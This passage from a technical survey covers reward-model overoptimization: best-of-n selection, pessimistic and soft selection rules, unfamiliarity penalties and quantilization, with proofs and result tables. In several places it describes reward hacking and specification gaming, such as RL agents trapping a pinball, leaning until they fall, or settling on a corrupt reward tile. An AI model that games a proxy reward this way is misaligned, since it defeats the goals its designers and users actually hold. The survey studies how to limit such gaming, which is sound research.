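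The assumption of independent rewards is a bigger simplification. It means that a comparison gives no information about any third response, so a policy choosing among new responses, as in the experiment, would gain nothing. Real reward models improve the choice because they learn features that good answers share across prompts, and p is a crude stand-in for this. The gold rewards also weren't normally distributed. In all four prompts the researchers examined, the distribution had a longer tail of bad responses than of good ones. The theory's explanation for the slow growth is therefore plausible, but the experiment supports it less strongly than it supports the slow growth itself.

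### Past the peak

The bound limits how much gold reward the policy can gain but doesn't imply that further optimization will reduce it. The proxy reward in the theory is a response's expected gold reward given the comparisons. With such a proxy, a policy's average gold reward equals its average proxy reward, so more optimization leads to a plateau. A response that appears in no comparison scores the average, μ. A trained reward model doesn't pull its scores toward the average when it has little evidence, so it scores some such responses far too high.

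Aouad and colleagues' statistics cover the height of the peak but not what happens after it, which Khalaf and colleagues describe in a very similar experiment. They sampled a pool of 12,600 responses per prompt from a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and trained small proxy reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 pairs from the same pool. Gold reward could fall past its peak even when every label was correct. The decline was more pronounced when they flipped a quarter of the labels, and more apparent when the proxy had less training data.

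In some runs, however, gold reward fell from the first extra sample, and in others it stagnated or fell and then recovered at large n. Still, the experiment shows that selection can lower gold reward without any change in the policy. Even 80,000 training pairs contain only about 1% of the pool, so nearly all the responses were new to the proxy, though similar to its training data.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, work out when a decline occurs. Rank the responses by proxy reward and let Q(u) be the average true reward at rank u, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. The expected true reward of best-of-n is then

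V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du

As n grows, the weight n uⁿ⁻¹ concentrates near u = 1. At n = 64, about half of it lies above the 99th percentile. If Q increases with u throughout, best-of-n never gets worse as n grows, so a decline requires Q to decrease over some range of u.

Whether Q declines depends on the proxy's errors. Independent normal errors again never cause a decline. If true reward has an upper limit, the true reward from best-of-n levels off with Laplace errors, whose tails shrink exponentially. With heavier tails, it eventually falls back to the reference policy's average. Even normal errors can make best-of-n worse than a random choice if they are largest on bad responses, since those responses then receive most of the extreme scores. In one simulation with this kind of decline, the proxy still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

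Gui and colleagues also examined 13 public reward models on five tasks whose answers can be checked without a model as judge. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the eighth of responses that the reward model scored highest was no worse than average. All six exceptions were in Python programming. One reward model did best at n = 2 and lost 6 percentage points of correctness by n = 32. Three others made the results worse as soon as n exceeded 1, by up to 17 points at n = 32. Declines seem uncommon at small n, but n = 32 is only 2.5 nats of optimization. The reward models were also general-purpose, so the results don't test the case where a reward model's training data matches the responses it scores.

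Another of their experiments separated the policy's distribution from the reward model's by keeping 256 answers per math problem fixed and changing only the text that the reward models read. With the question and answer in the normal format, none of four reward models showed a clear decline on either of two benchmarks. When they removed the question, one model peaked at n = 4 on the harder benchmark and lost 6 points by n = 256. The clear decline disappeared when they replaced the question with a placeholder, so the unusual chat format was probably part of the cause. An unfamiliar input can therefore make a reward model fail even when the policy's answers don't change.

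### Which responses to compare

More comparisons help, but random pairs rarely compare two of the responses that strong optimization tends to select. Best-of-100 returns a response that the proxy ranks in the top 1% in 63% of cases. Only one random pair in 10,000 contains two responses from that top 1%, or about 30 pairs in 300,000.

In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that errors among the best responses cause most overoptimization. In their model, true rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the proxy reassigns these values among responses without changing their distribution. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the optimized policy is only 1.3 nats from the reference policy but puts 63% of its probability on the top-scoring tenth of responses. A proxy that misorders only the best responses therefore looks acceptable at small KL distances but fails at larger ones.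 One that ranks only the top tenth correctly comes close to the ideal result at moderate distances.

Good examples for this purpose are scarce in the reference policy's own output, so Zhang and colleagues took them from stronger models. They warn that a reward model trained directly on such answers may learn superficial features of them, so they had GPT-4.1 compare the answers and write a grading checklist for each prompt. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model against these checklists and measured how often its answers beat those of a stronger version of the model. On one set of general prompts, the win rate was 33.5% with checklists based on a pair of good answers, 36.8% with a pair of better answers, and 39.7% with four varied pairs of better answers.

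Developers can also get more top-ranked responses into the data by using best-of-n to build the comparisons. They draw n responses, have an annotator pick the best, and pair it with another candidate. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, show that a larger n makes the preferences clearer but narrows the range of comparisons. When the rejected response is an independent sample, the learned reward is the log density ratio between best-of-n and the reference policy, which preserves the true ranking. If every response is rare, responses at the 90th and 80th percentiles differ in learned reward by

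(n − 1) ln(0.9/0.8)

That is 0.12 at n = 2 and 1.8 at n = 16, so the predicted preference for the better response rises from 53% to 85%. The larger gap can withstand much larger estimation errors. But both members of a pair come from the lower half only if all n candidates do, which happens a quarter of the time at n = 2 and once in 65,000 at n = 16. At n = 16, the reward model therefore gets almost no direct evidence about how to rank mediocre responses.

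Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large n when labels are scarce and a small n when they are plentiful. On UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions, 2,048 comparisons with n = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 with n = 2, although the n = 2 setup needed half as many generated responses. In a synthetic test with abundant labels, n = 2 beat n = 8 by up to 10 percentage points, but a smaller n did not win on the real data.

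Pukdee and colleagues also varied which responses went into the candidate sets. For a safety dataset, the reward model's accuracy improved when they oversampled low-scoring responses and dropped when they oversampled high-scoring ones. This seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues' advice, but the two groups measured different things. Pukdee and colleagues tested the reward model on fixed pairs, such as a harmful answer and an acceptable one, and left open the effect on later optimization. Zhang and colleagues tested the policy after RL, which is more relevant here because strong optimization selects the highest-scoring responses.

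### New comparisons for a policy that moves

Aouad and colleagues did not train a policy. Training changes a policy's responses, so the original comparisons gradually stop representing them. Developers often collect new comparisons to cover the changed responses. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, did this for four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In each round, they sampled pairs of responses from the latest policy, trained a new proxy reward model and ran PPO again.

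Overoptimization tended to shrink from round to round, and gold reward rose most when each proxy was trained on comparisons from all rounds so far. For most variants, the gains became small after three rounds. A little overoptimization remained after the fourth round in every variant. Some of it may come from errors on familiar responses, but PPO also moves away from the latest data within each round, so the experiment doesn't show that selection alone causes it.

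## When best-of-n gets worse with more samples, and how pessimism stops it

In some experiments, best-of-n lowers the true reward once n is large enough. Huang and colleagues prove that this loss can be severe even when the reward model is accurate on most responses. They also design a selection rule with a guarantee that holds however many samples it draws.

### Regret, coverage and average error

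For each prompt, the analysis compares a selection rule with a target policy π*, which can be any policy that earns a high true reward. Regret is the target's average true reward minus the selection rule's. If the target averages 0.9 and best-of-n averages 0.7, the regret is 0.2.

How small the regret can be depends partly on coverage, measured by the target's coefficient C, its average density ratio. It also depends on the reward model's mean squared error under the reference policy. With r for the proxy reward and r* for the true reward, this is

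ε² = Σ π₀(y) (r(y) − r*(y))²

A small ε means the reward model is accurate on ordinary responses. If rewards range from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.01 would be excellent.

Errors can be larger on the responses that optimization favors, but the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality used in the first section limits them. To derive the limit, let Δ(y) be the size of the error on response y, and let w(y) be the density ratio of an optimized policy π. The policy's average error is Σ π₀(y) w(y) Δ(y), and the inequality gives

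Σ π₀(y) w(y) Δ(y) ≤ √(Σ π₀(y) w(y)²) × √(Σ π₀(y) Δ(y)²)

The second factor on the right is ε. The first is the square root of the policy's coverage coefficient, which equals 1 + 2χ². Therefore

average error under π ≤ ε √(1 + 2χ²(π‖π₀))

The error equals the bound only if the error on each response is proportional to its density ratio, which means the policy has moved most toward the responses that the reward model misjudges most. Real reward models need not err in this pattern, so the actual error can be far below the bound.

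Still, no selection rule can do much better in the worst case. Huang and colleagues prove that when the coverage coefficient C is at least 16, every rule has a regret of at least ε√C/4 for some choice of rewards.

### Too few samples and too many

For best-of-n, with rewards between 0 and 1 and constant factors left out, the regret is at most

C ln(1/ε)/n + ε√n

The first term covers the risk that n samples contain nothing as good as the target's responses. Its derivation uses a hypothetical rule that has access to the target policy and imitates it by rejection sampling. The rule goes through the same n samples and accepts each sample y with probability min(1, w*(y)/M), where w* is the target's density ratio. The imitation is imperfect because responses with ratios above M come up too rarely, but these hold at most C/M of the target's probability. The rule may also accept none of the samples,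 with probability about exp(−n/M). Setting M to n/ln(1/ε) makes that probability about ε and C/M equal to the first term.

Best-of-n picks the response with the highest proxy reward from the same samples, so its proxy reward is at least as high as the imitator's. The second term accounts for the difference between proxy and true reward. Best-of-n makes any response at most n times as likely, so its coverage coefficient is at most n and, by the inequality above, its average error is at most ε√n.

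The table shows both terms for C = 2 and ε = 0.01.

| n | Too few samples | Reward errors | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| 95 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The terms balance near n = 95, at a KL divergence of about 3.6 nats. By n = 10,000 the error term reaches 1, the maximum reward, so the bound no longer rules out losing all the reward. These values of n are only illustrative because of the missing constants. A developer also rarely knows C or ε, and both vary from prompt to prompt.

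### An accurate reward model and a rare bad answer

A rising upper bound doesn't prove that results get worse, so Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which they do. The simplest has only three possible responses. With C = 2, ε = 0.01 and n = 10,000, it looks like this:

| Response | Reference probability | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 50% | 0.99 | 1 |
| Bad answer, scored correctly | 49.995% | 0 | 0 |
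| Bad answer, overrated | 0.005% | 1 | 0 |

The proxy is completely wrong about the overrated answer, but that answer is so rare that the root-mean-square error is only 0.01. Best-of-n returns the overrated answer whenever it is among the samples. At n = 10, the chance of this is 0.05%, and the average true reward is above 0.99. The chance rises to 39% at n = 10,000 and 99% at n = 100,000.

So selection within the support can fail almost completely, even when the reward model's average error is at most 0.01. The loss matches the error term in the bound up to a constant.

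In this example, a developer who chose n = 10 would have no problem. Huang and colleagues show that in other cases even the best choice of n leaves more regret than necessary. With C held roughly constant, the regret shrinks only in proportion to ε^(2/3), whereas the best achievable regret shrinks in proportion to ε. In these cases, the target policy favors responses more strongly the rarer they are, so its largest density ratio far exceeds its average one. An n large enough to find the rare good responses also brings in overrated ones.

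If the target's largest density ratio is about the same as its average, best-of-n with the right n comes close to the best achievable regret. In the three-response example both ratios are 2, and the bound for this case gives a regret of about 0.04 at n = 9, again ignoring constants.

### Selecting with a chi-squared penalty

Pessimism is a principle from offline RL. It judges each option by a cautious lower estimate of its value, so options with little data behind them become less attractive. Huang and colleagues apply it in an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism, which doesn't retrain the model. The algorithm approximates the policy that maximizes average proxy reward minus β times the chi-squared divergence. That policy has the form

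π(y) = π₀(y) × max(0, (r(y) − λ)/β)

Responses that score below the threshold λ get no probability. Above it, the density ratio rises in a straight line with the proxy reward. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw n responses from the reference policy and score them.
2. Find the λ for which max(0, (r(y) − λ)/β) averages 1 over these responses, so that the new probabilities add up to 1.
3. Compute M = (1 − λ)/β, the density ratio of a response with the maximum reward.
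4. Go through a batch of n responses, accept each with probability equal to its density ratio divided by M, and return the first one accepted.
5. If the batch runs out, return one more sample from the reference policy.

In the three-response example with β = 0.0071, λ is 0.976. The good answer becomes twice as likely as before and the overrated answer 3.4 times as likely, so the algorithm returns the overrated answer about 0.02% of the time. More samples make the estimate of λ more precise but don't change these ratios. Best-of-n with n = 10,000 makes the overrated answer nearly 8,000 times as likely as before.

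To see why the guarantee doesn't weaken as n grows, let C be the target's coverage coefficient and C′ that of the penalized policy.

- The penalized policy maximizes proxy reward minus β times chi-squared divergence. The target's proxy reward can therefore exceed its own by at most β(C − C′)/2.
- Replacing proxy rewards with true rewards adds at most ε√C for the target and ε√C′ for the penalized policy.
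- For any positive β, ε√C′ is at most ε²/(2β) + βC′/2.

In the sum, the two terms with C′ cancel:

regret ≤ ε√C + βC/2 + ε²/(2β)

The penalty thus grows fast enough to offset the largest error the policy's movement could cause. With β = ε/√C, the regret is at most 2ε√C, which is 0.028 for C = 2 and ε = 0.01. The number of samples doesn't appear in this bound and affects only how closely the algorithm approximates the policy. A close approximation takes about 1/β samples times a logarithmic factor, or roughly 1,400 here. With a KL penalty, the number of samples needed would grow exponentially with 1/β.

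The guarantee is a lower bound on performance. An algorithm that beats the bound at small n can still get worse as n grows, but it can't fall below the bound. The user must also choose β, whose ideal value depends on C and ε. If β is far too small, the term ε²/(2β) becomes large and the guarantee is weak.

### Results on math problems

Huang and colleagues tested the algorithm on questions with checkable answers, so the true reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They sampled about 20,000 answers per question from several small open models and scored them with four public reward models. The table shows the relative change in Mistral-7B's accuracy compared with a single answer. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, and MATH contains harder problems. Best-of-n used 8,192 samples, and the pessimistic algorithm was limited to the same number.

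| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-n | GSM8K, pessimism | MATH, best-of-n | MATH, pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | −12% | +4% | −20% | +10% |
| Gemma-RM | +22% | +25% | +47% | +46% |
| Llama-RM | +58% | +57% | +133% | +130% |
| ArmoRM | +64% | +53% | +102% | +91% |

With OASST, the smallest and weakest of the reward models, choosing the highest-scoring of 8,192 answers was worse than taking the first one. Pessimism turned that loss into a small gain. With ArmoRM, pessimism instead gave up part of the benefit of a good reward model. On one GSM8K question that Huang and colleagues examined, no incorrect answer scored as high under ArmoRM as the best correct ones. In such a case, more samples only help best-of-n, so pessimism has no benefit.

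The comparison favors pessimism because the researchers report its results at the best β but keep n fixed for best-of-n. When they also tuned n, the two methods performed about equally well. They attribute this to the all-or-nothing reward, under which the ideal policy raises the probability of every correct answer by the same factor. Its largest and average density ratios are therefore equal, which makes best-of-n nearly optimal at the right n. A test on open-ended questions was too noisy to show whether either method was better.

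These public reward models learned from other data, so the losses may include extrapolation error even though every answer came from the reference policy.

### Win rate instead of average reward

Adam Block, who worked on the pessimistic algorithm, later argued with Sriraman in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) that the case against tuned best-of-n depends on what one measures. Multiplying all proxy rewards by ten, for example, changes their mean squared error but not which response best-of-n selects. They also note that reward models usually learn from comparisons, which contain no absolute scores.

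They therefore change the assumptions. Regret is now the difference in win rate, the probability that a policy's response beats a fresh sample from the reference policy, with ties counting half. In place of ε they use the pairwise error e, which is how often the proxy and the true reward disagree about which of two reference samples is better. For coverage they use the part of the target's probability that exceeds M times the reference probability:

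E(M) = Σ max(0, π*(y) − M π₀(y))

Without constants, the regret of best-of-n is at most

n e ln(1/e) + E(n/ln(1/e))

Sriraman and Block also prove that no selection rule can guarantee less regret than the smallest value of M e + E(M) over all M. Best-of-n with a well-chosen n is therefore optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

The earlier proof of suboptimality relied on rare responses that greatly affect average reward but barely affect the win rate. Moving from a response at the 99th percentile to one at the 99.99th adds only about one percentage point to the win rate, even if the second response has a far higher reward.

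Too many samples still do harm under the new assumptions. In the three-response example, the pairwise error is only 0.0075%, but n times that error is 0.75 at n = 10,000. Sriraman and Block therefore propose a variant that draws n responses, keeps the share 1/M with the highest proxy rewards, and returns one of these at random. No response becomes more than about M times as likely, and the regret is at most

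E(M) + M e + 1/n

More samples reduce only the last term. With M = 10, the variant returns the overrated answer about 0.05% of the time, whether n is 100 or 100,000. The variant needs no rejection sampling and no estimate of λ. The developer still has to choose M, so Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-n to remain the usual choice where large n is not a concern. They also prove that chi-squared pessimism can do worse than their variant on win rate by an arbitrarily large factor.

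The two analyses are compatible, and which one applies depends on how much the size of a loss matters. A slightly clumsy answer and a dangerous one each count as one lost comparison, so a policy can have a high win rate and still occasionally do serious damage. Sriraman and Block acknowledge that a small pairwise error does not guarantee a small regret in average reward. Win rate may be the better measure for chatbot style, but average reward is more informative for rare, severe failures.

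### Softer selection and tuning with true rewards

Khalaf and colleagues examine soft best-of-n, a simpler way to restrain selection. It draws n responses and returns response yᵢ with probability proportional to exp(λ r(yᵢ)), where λ now stands for the strength of selection. At λ = 0 every response is equally likely to be returned, and at very large λ the method becomes ordinary best-of-n. With λ fixed, more samples bring the result closer to the exact solution of the KL-penalized problem with β = 1/λ.

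Soft best-of-n therefore also lets the number of samples and the strength of selection be set separately. In the three-response example with many samples, it returns the overrated answer about 0.01% of the time at λ = 10 and 69% of the time at λ = 1,000. The highest possible density ratio grows exponentially with λ, so a badly chosen λ does more harm than a badly chosen M.

HedgeTune, an algorithm from the same paper, chooses such settings by looking for the n or λ at which the average true reward peaks on a sample of responses with known proxy and true rewards. Its settings can be less cautious than those from pessimism because it measures the reward model's actual errors instead of relying on an assumption about the worst possible error. But it needs true rewards, and its settings are only reliable for prompts like those in the sample.

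Khalaf and colleagues state that true reward has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger, which would make the peak easy to find. This needs the further condition that true reward changes direction at most once as proxy rank rises. Suppose the top 0.1% of answers by proxy reward are correct, the next 9.9% are wrong, the next 40% are correct and the bottom half are wrong. Best-of-n then returns a correct answer 61% of the time at n = 3, 7% at n = 30 and 63% at n = 1,000. A search that stopped at the first peak would miss the later recovery.

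### Penalizing unfamiliar responses

The rules so far limit how much more likely any response can become, whether or not the reward model is likely to misjudge it. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider this too conservative because it holds back good responses along with overrated ones. Their method, called caution, instead lowers each response's score according to how unfamiliar it looks.

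To measure how unfamiliar a response is, the method trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal features, meaning the numbers that its first ten layers compute from the response. The network is trained on the base model's own answers to GSM8K training questions, so its prediction error is low on similar answers and high on unusual ones. The method subtracts a multiple of this error from the proxy reward and picks the answer with the highest result. The idea comes from curiosity in RL, where the same kind of error serves as a bonus for exploring new situations.

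Yu and colleagues used OASST to choose among up to 512 answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Besides GSM8K, they tested MATH-500 (harder math problems) and BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning tasks). The table shows accuracy at the best n and at n = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
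| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K and also raised the peak. The base model generated all the candidates, and the predictor learned from that same model's answers what counts as familiar. This suggests that much of the harm at large n comes from answers that are unusual even among the model's own samples, which would be extrapolation error inside the reference policy's support.

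But the last row of the table weakens this explanation. Selecting by the penalty alone, without the reward model's score, beat the reward model on every dataset, even at the reward model's best n. So familiar answers must be correct more often, regardless of any errors the reward model makes on unfamiliar ones. On the two harder datasets, adding the reward model's score to the penalty made the results worse.

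An example from GSM8K suggests one reason. The reward model ranked a long, wrong answer about laundry first among 1,000, although it lacked the required format for the final number, and the penalty moved it to 996th. For another question, the penalty moved a short, correct and properly formatted answer from 976th to first. By favoring the usual format, the penalty could raise accuracy even if the reward model's errors were no larger on unfamiliar answers.

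Another comparison somewhat favors the extrapolation account. The penalty worked much less well when the predictor had to match the features of a random network instead of the reward model's, with a best accuracy of 74.9% at n = 512, compared with 81.0%. So the penalty has to measure unfamiliarity in terms relevant to the reward model. But the reward model's features also carry information about format and quality, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from avoiding extrapolation.

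Yu and colleagues support their method with a simplified theory in which the true reward depends on some features of a response and the proxy also depends on other, irrelevant features. If the irrelevant part of the proxy score varies as much as the genuine part, best-of-n achieves 71% of the best possible reward at every n, while selection with an ideal penalty approaches 100%. The theory shows how a penalty can help, but it can't explain the decline in the experiments because best-of-n never gets worse with more samples in it. A clearer test would compare the reward model's errors on familiar and unfamiliar answers that are equally likely to be correct.

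## Imitating the best-scoring share of demonstrations: quantilization

Sriraman and Block's rule, which keeps the top-scoring share of a batch and returns one member of that share at random, closely resembles an older AI safety proposal called quantilization. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described and named it in a 2016 workshop paper about powerful AI systems whose goals leave out something people care about. MIRI's announcement of the paper, *New paper*, gives the example of a system whose task is to win money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash.

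A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, which serves as the reference policy. This could be the actions people take in a given situation, weighted by frequency. The quantilizer ranks these actions by proxy reward and picks one at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.1, it picks from the top 10%. With q = 1, it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches zero, it always takes the highest-scoring action in the distribution's support.

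The random choice matters because an agent that accepts any action above some threshold could still choose an extreme one, such as building a second AI system that maximizes the proxy. A quantilizer will rarely do this if people rarely do it.

### The guarantee

Picking at random from the top fraction q multiplies the probability of each action there by 1/q and gives every other action zero. (An action that straddles the boundary gets a smaller increase.) No density ratio exceeds 1/q, so for any cost c(y) that is never negative,

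Σ π(y) c(y) ≤ Σ (π₀(y)/q) c(y) = (1/q) Σ π₀(y) c(y)

The expected cost is at most 1/q times its value under the base distribution. This bound holds even if the designers don't know what the cost is and the proxy doesn't include it.

No other rule with this guarantee achieves a higher average proxy reward. If the guarantee has to hold for every possible cost, no action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it is in the demonstrations, because the entire cost might fall on that action. A quantilizer maximizes average proxy reward within this limit by making the top-scoring actions 1/q times as likely, starting from the highest score, until their probabilities add up to 1.

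To see the effect of q, suppose the base distribution consists of human trading strategies, and one in a million would crash the market at a cost of $10 billion. Suppose also that this strategy would earn the trader more than any other. The profit figures below are invented.

| q | Average profit | Chance of a crash | Expected cost of crashes | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
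| 0.1 | $500,000 | 1 in 100,000 | $100,000 | $400,000 |
| 0.01 | $800,000 | 1 in 10,000 | $1,000,000 | −$200,000 |

A system that maximized profit would crash the market every time. The 0.1-quantilizer does best here because it can already get most of the available profit, and lowering q further would keep raising the expected cost in proportion to 1/q.

### Best-of-n under the same cap

Best-of-n has the same kind of guarantee, with n in place of 1/q, because it makes no response more than n times as likely. Sriraman and Block's rule approximates a quantilizer when applied to a large batch, with q equal to the share it keeps.

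A quantilizer raises the probability of every response in the top share as much as the cap allows, whereas best-of-n does so only at the very top of the ranking. The table compares the two methods when each individual response is rare.

| | 0.01-quantilizer | Best-of-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest possible density ratio | 100 | 100 |
| KL divergence | 4.6 nats | 3.6 nats |
| Coverage coefficient | 100 | 50 |
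| Chance of returning a response from the top 1% | 100% | 63% |
| Win rate against the base, as scored by the proxy | 99.5% | 99.0% |

The quantilizer's KL divergence is ln(1/q), because its density ratio is 1/q wherever it puts any probability. That is almost one nat more than best-of-n at the same cap. The quantilizer wins more often at the same cap, but best-of-n wins more often at the same KL divergence. For example, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 and best-of-271 both have a KL divergence of about 4.6 nats, but the quantilizer wins 99.5% of the time and best-of-271 wins 99.6%. This fits a result in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) that best-of-n achieves essentially the highest win rate for a given KL divergence. The cap matters more than KL divergence to a developer worried about rare, severe harms, because the cap limits the expected harm.

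*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of a rare hack that can be used to compare the two. Two common outputs each have a base probability of 49% and have true values of 0.9 and 0.6. A third output, the hack, has a base probability of 2% and a true value of 0.4. The proxy scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so it ranks the two common outputs in the correct order but puts the hack first.

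| Cap (1/q or n) | Quantilizer: chance of the hack | Quantilizer: true value | Best-of-n: chance of the hack | Best-of-n: true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.74 | 2% | 0.74 |
| 2 | 4% | 0.88 | 4% | 0.81 |
| 10 | 20% | 0.80 | 18% | 0.81 |
| 50 | 100% | 0.40 | 64% | 0.58 |

With a cap of 2, the quantilizer does better because it drops the mediocre output completely. With a cap of 50, it returns only the hack, which fills the entire top 2%. A quantilizer is useful when q is well above the hack's base probability and fails completely once q falls to that level.

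### A gridworld with one corrupt tile

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, tested a version of quantilization in a simulated world of 25 tiles. One, two or four goal tiles each have a true reward of 0.9. One corrupt tile appears to give a reward of 1 but has a true reward of zero, and the remaining tiles give 0.1. An agent can move one tile at a time or stay where it is.

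Their quantilizing agent wanders at random until it has visited every tile. It then picks a random tile with an observed reward of at least δ, goes there and stays. They compared it with Q-learning, a standard RL algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action and usually takes the one with the highest estimate, and with softmax Q-learning, which takes actions with higher estimates more often. The table shows average observed reward followed by average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs.

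| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.92, 0.01 | 0.92, 0.03 | 0.92, 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.67, 0.03 | 0.67, 0.07 | 0.66, 0.11 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.2 | 0.84, 0.38 | 0.93, 0.59 | 0.92, 0.74 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.5 | 0.94, 0.13 | 0.93, 0.62 | 0.93, 0.67 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.8 | 0.98, 0.05 | 0.94, 0.50 | 0.92, 0.77 |

The Q-learning agent learned to spend almost all its time on the corrupt tile. It had visited that tile many times and the reward it observed there was wrong, so extrapolation did not cause the failure.

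The quantilizing agent earned about as much observed reward as Q-learning and usually far more true reward. With g goal tiles and one corrupt tile above the threshold, an agent that chooses evenly among them should earn a true reward of 0.9 × g/(g + 1), which is 0.45, 0.60 and 0.72 for the three worlds. The results for two and four goal tiles are close to these values. With one goal tile, the true reward is mostly much lower and falls as δ rises, even though the same two tiles pass all three thresholds. The agent's definition doesn't explain this, so the agent in the experiment probably did not choose evenly between the two tiles.

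Individual runs also vary widely around these averages. The agent picks one tile and stays there, so a run usually ends with almost the full reward or almost none. Quantilization made the bad outcome less likely but not less severe.

Everitt and colleagues prove a guarantee for worlds with many good states. Let ρ be the share of states that are corrupt, and suppose that at least a share 1 − δ of all states have an observed reward of δ or more. At most ρ/(1 − δ) of the states above the threshold are then corrupt, so the agent's average true reward is at least

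δ (1 − ρ/(1 − δ))

The best threshold is δ = 1 − √ρ, which gives a guarantee of (1 − √ρ)². If 0.1% of states are corrupt, the guarantee is 0.94. It depends on good states being much more common than corrupt ones.

Not every kind of randomness helps. If dozens of actions lead to the corrupt state and only one leads to a good state, softmax Q-learning ends up in the corrupt state nearly every time. A quantilizer that chooses between states rather than actions reaches each state half the time. Choosing at random among high-scoring policies can also fail, because many policies may collect their reward from the same corrupt state. The general version of the quantilizer therefore looks for policies that earn their rewards in separate sets of states, but Everitt and colleagues say it takes too many resources to use in practice.

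### Three tasks with human demonstrations

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) applied quantilization to recordings of people playing games. The method ranks the recorded games by proxy reward, keeps the top fraction q, and trains a network to copy the actions in them. The RL agents instead trained directly on the proxy reward.

| Task | Recorded games | Proxy reward | True reward | What the RL agent learned |
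|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is | Minus one point per step taken | Stay on the right-hand hill without finishing |
| Hopper (a one-legged robot) | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Time before falling plus distance covered | Lean forward and fall over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Trap the ball between two bumpers |

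Carey compared quantilizers with q as low as 0.01 to plain imitation and to the RL agents. The quantilizers earned more true reward than the RL agents in all three tasks. In Hopper, the 0.01-quantilizer also did substantially better than imitation, while larger values of q made little difference. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The abstract's claim that quantilization beats the baselines is therefore true for RL in all three tasks, but for imitation only in Hopper.

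Hopper gives the best evidence that staying within the training distribution can help. In the demonstrations, people who leaned farther forward also tended to hop better, so the proxy was informative there. But the RL agent, which could try any movement, fell over when it optimized the same proxy. We would expect this result if leaving the training distribution caused the harm.

The results were less encouraging in Mountain Car, where smaller values of q also raised the proxy reward but the quantilizers didn't match imitation on the true reward. The proxy may have favored worse games or, more simply, the network may have had too few games to learn to copy them well. The top 1% contains 38 games in Hopper, nine in Mountain Car and only four in Video Pinball. Carey reports no value of q at which the quantilizers began to game the proxy, so the experiments don't show where selection among demonstrations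 becomes harmful.

### When quantilization beats imitation and full optimization

In a theoretical analysis, Carey splits the true reward into the proxy reward and a hidden part that the proxy leaves out. He assumes that the demonstrators do reasonably well on the hidden part, averaging at least −k. For example, a teacher may forget to mention a danger but will mostly avoid it. The strategy with the best guarantee then depends on how good or bad the hidden part can be.

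Suppose first that it can never be positive, so the proxy can overrate a behavior but not underrate it. The cost bound above then guarantees a quantilizer a true reward of at least its average proxy reward minus k/q. No strategy with the same cap on its density ratio can guarantee more. A quantilizer has a better guarantee than imitation if its average proxy reward is higher by more than

k (1/q − 1)

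In the trading example, k is $10,000, so q = 0.1 has to add more than $90,000 of profit, and it adds $480,000. If k is zero, the demonstrators never do anything with a hidden cost, and the designers can safely take the highest-scoring action that occurs in the demonstrations. If the proxy scores all behaviors alike, imitation is best because there is nothing to gain by departing from it.

If hidden losses are at most c but hidden gains can be arbitrarily large, full optimization guarantees the highest possible proxy reward minus c, and imitation guarantees the demonstrators' average minus k. One of these guarantees is always better than that of any intermediate value of q.

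If hidden gains and losses are both unlimited, only pure imitation has any guarantee, because a quantilizer makes some behaviors rarer and others more common. For example, if half of the demonstrators' actions do great hidden good and the other half do equally great hidden harm, the average is zero and the demonstrations look adequate. But selection by proxy reward might keep only the harmful half. MIRI's announcement also mentions this weakness, in cases where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value.

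Some methods that mix imitation and optimization fail even in the first case. Suppose a system scores each action by proxy reward plus a bonus for resembling the demonstrations, and always takes the top action. If the demonstrators chose that action one time in a billion, its density ratio is a billion. A quantilizer is protected because it spreads its choices over many actions.

### Small fractions and repeated choices

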